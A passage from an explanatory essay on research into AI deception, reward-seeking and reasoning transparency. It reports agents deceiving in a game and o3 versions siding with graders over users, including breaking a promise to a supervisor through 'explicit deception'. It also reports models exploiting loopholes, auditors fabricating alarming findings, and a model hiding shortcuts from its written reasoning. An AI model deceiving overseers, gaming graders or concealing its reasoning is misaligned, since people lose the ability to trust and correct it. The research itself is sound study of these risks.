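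The difference was much larger when Shi and colleagues counted deceptions per opportunity to communicate, because competing agents tended to stop talking and hoard resources. Competing agents also premeditated about 80% of their deceptive rounds, compared with about 19% for agents with compatible goals. Premeditated deception mostly meant keeping quiet. Between 61% and 93% of those rounds contained no deceptive message, so someone who checked only the messages would have missed the deception in them.

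Fabrication was two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones, as the settlement's resources ran down. But the agents seem to have had these habits before the game began, so the experiment provides little evidence about what training on such a game would produce. An unplanned falsehood from an agent who shares everyone else's goals may also be closer to a careless mistake than to a lie.

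### Learning what the grader wants

If a model learns to predict what an automatic check will reward, it can also tailor its answers to the check, as a speaker might to an audience. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, chosen for illustration. A user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number, but other text in the prompt showed that the grader, the program that scores responses, would reward even numbers. The model gave an even number.

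A grader usually rewards what the user wants, and then a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do the task. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In these, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy writes in the first style, then

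$$R(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't})$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader, and negative when it sides with users.

The logic is the same as in the definition of truth-tracking, with the grader's preferences in place of the facts.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of training for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less. This shift towards the grader was clear on short programming tasks, but smaller and less certain on some others.

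They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to complete a coding task. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

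The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version could evidently keep a promise, since it nearly always did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one case where it believed the opposite, it described its plan as "explicit deception" in its reasoning and then carried it out. The late version was also much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded in a second test, where it could falsify reports to a regulator.

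To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training. The method itself could also be biased towards the grader, though a constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew as o3's training went on.

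The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. It differs from o3 in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

Rewarding a model for cheating seems to make it more attentive to graders. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one feature of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader averaged 86 points for the cheating-trained version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding averages were 15 and 2 points.

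Models can find such opportunities without instructions. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, including a flawed measure of success and a chance for models to evaluate themselves. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes. So an automatic check protects accuracy only if its designers have closed off easier ways to pass it.

### More variety in training

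More varied training, the usual remedy for a bad habit, may not discourage a model from guessing what the grader will reward, because guessing works wherever there is a grader. Variety can help when a habit works only under particular conditions. In one case, a program that earned reward for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin around during training would make that habit fail.

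*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training problems. If they are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward on 1,000 problems. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, it can earn reward on only ten. A strategy that works on every kind can earn reward on all 10,000 in both cases, so more variety favors the general strategy. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough extra variety lets reward-seeking reasoning win even if it is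 very rare at the start. It can't be completely absent, though. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait associated with success could not spread if none of the available responses showed it.

Working out the right answer also helps with nearly every kind of problem. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many of them and doesn't depend on guessing what a grader will reward. So training on varied problems may favour both careful reasoning and reward-seeking, just as a creature with many goals does better with accurate perception, whatever else it learns. Which of the two gains more presumably depends on how easy each is to learn and how often the model already does it.

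Adding problems doesn't necessarily separate a model that answers accurately from one that predicts what its grader will accept. If the predictions are correct, the second model gets full marks on every problem, including those where the grader is wrong and the accurate model loses marks. If the grader is never wrong, both models score the same because only correct answers earn marks. They give different answers later, on tasks where the check is missing or bad.

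### Tasks without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. We would expect this if training on checkable problems mainly improves the skills those problems need. Some of the gap could also come from measurement, because progress is harder to see on tasks where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

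Most of the evidence that trained reasoning carries over comes from new tasks that still have right answers. Examples include the political headlines in Kim and colleagues' experiment and the new story questions on which DebateQD's persuasive strategies still worked well. These results show that a model has learned more than the details of its training problems, but they can't show how it reasons about a question such as whether a city should build a tram line.

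Investigations fall in between, because there is a fact to discover but the report can take any form. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditor models to question other models and find out whether they had hidden behaviours. In one version, they planted a behaviour in every target and rewarded each investigation with a pass or fail. In another, they scored investigations by how concerning the findings were. Under these rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established.

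Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same target worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare, because an auditor never loses by reporting a planted behaviour if every target has one. With both changes, an auditor based on the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm.

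So the researchers recovered some of the benefits of an answer key on an open-ended task, but only because they had planted the answers. For a question such as the tram line, nobody can prepare targets for which the truth is known.

### Judging the working instead of the answer

A developer who can't check an answer might read the model's working and reward good reasoning directly, but this trains the model to write its working for a reader. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but that didn't mean it took fewer, as the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

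Even without such a penalty, a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its behavior. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 acted to suit the grader in 39% to 42% of cases but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that when a model's instructions conflict with what it has learned to do, it often writes plausible justifications for doing what it learned.

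This is motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion comes first and the reasons are made to fit it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of it inside three small models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer that appeared to be the model's own, or a label in the prompt that marked one choice as correct. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, they counted its reasoning as motivated. To study hidden influence, they kept only cases where the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint.

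They then trained a probe, a program that makes predictions from a model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any of its reasoning, the probe could predict to some extent whether the hint would change the answer. Given one case where it would and one where it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also set the harder task of separating models that had switched to the suggested option from those that would have chosen it anyway. The early probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that could read all of the written reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning was finished did better, so the internal activity contained information about the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano had missed.

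In one of the models, a probe could also tell which option the hint had favoured. Its accuracy was 99% at the beginning of the working, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer.

The early probe is some evidence that these models decide first and find reasons afterwards, like the people in Haidt's account of moral judgment, but it is weaker than it looks. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it doesn't know the answer, so the probe could be detecting uncertainty about the question instead of a decision already made. It is also quite reasonable for someone who is unsure to follow an expert's suggestion, though it is misleading to present the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

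The models gave in to hints least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions. In algebra, a model can work through the problem and compare the suggested answer with its own result. Common-sense questions seldom allow such a check, so a plausible reason for the suggested option is easier to find and harder to refute.
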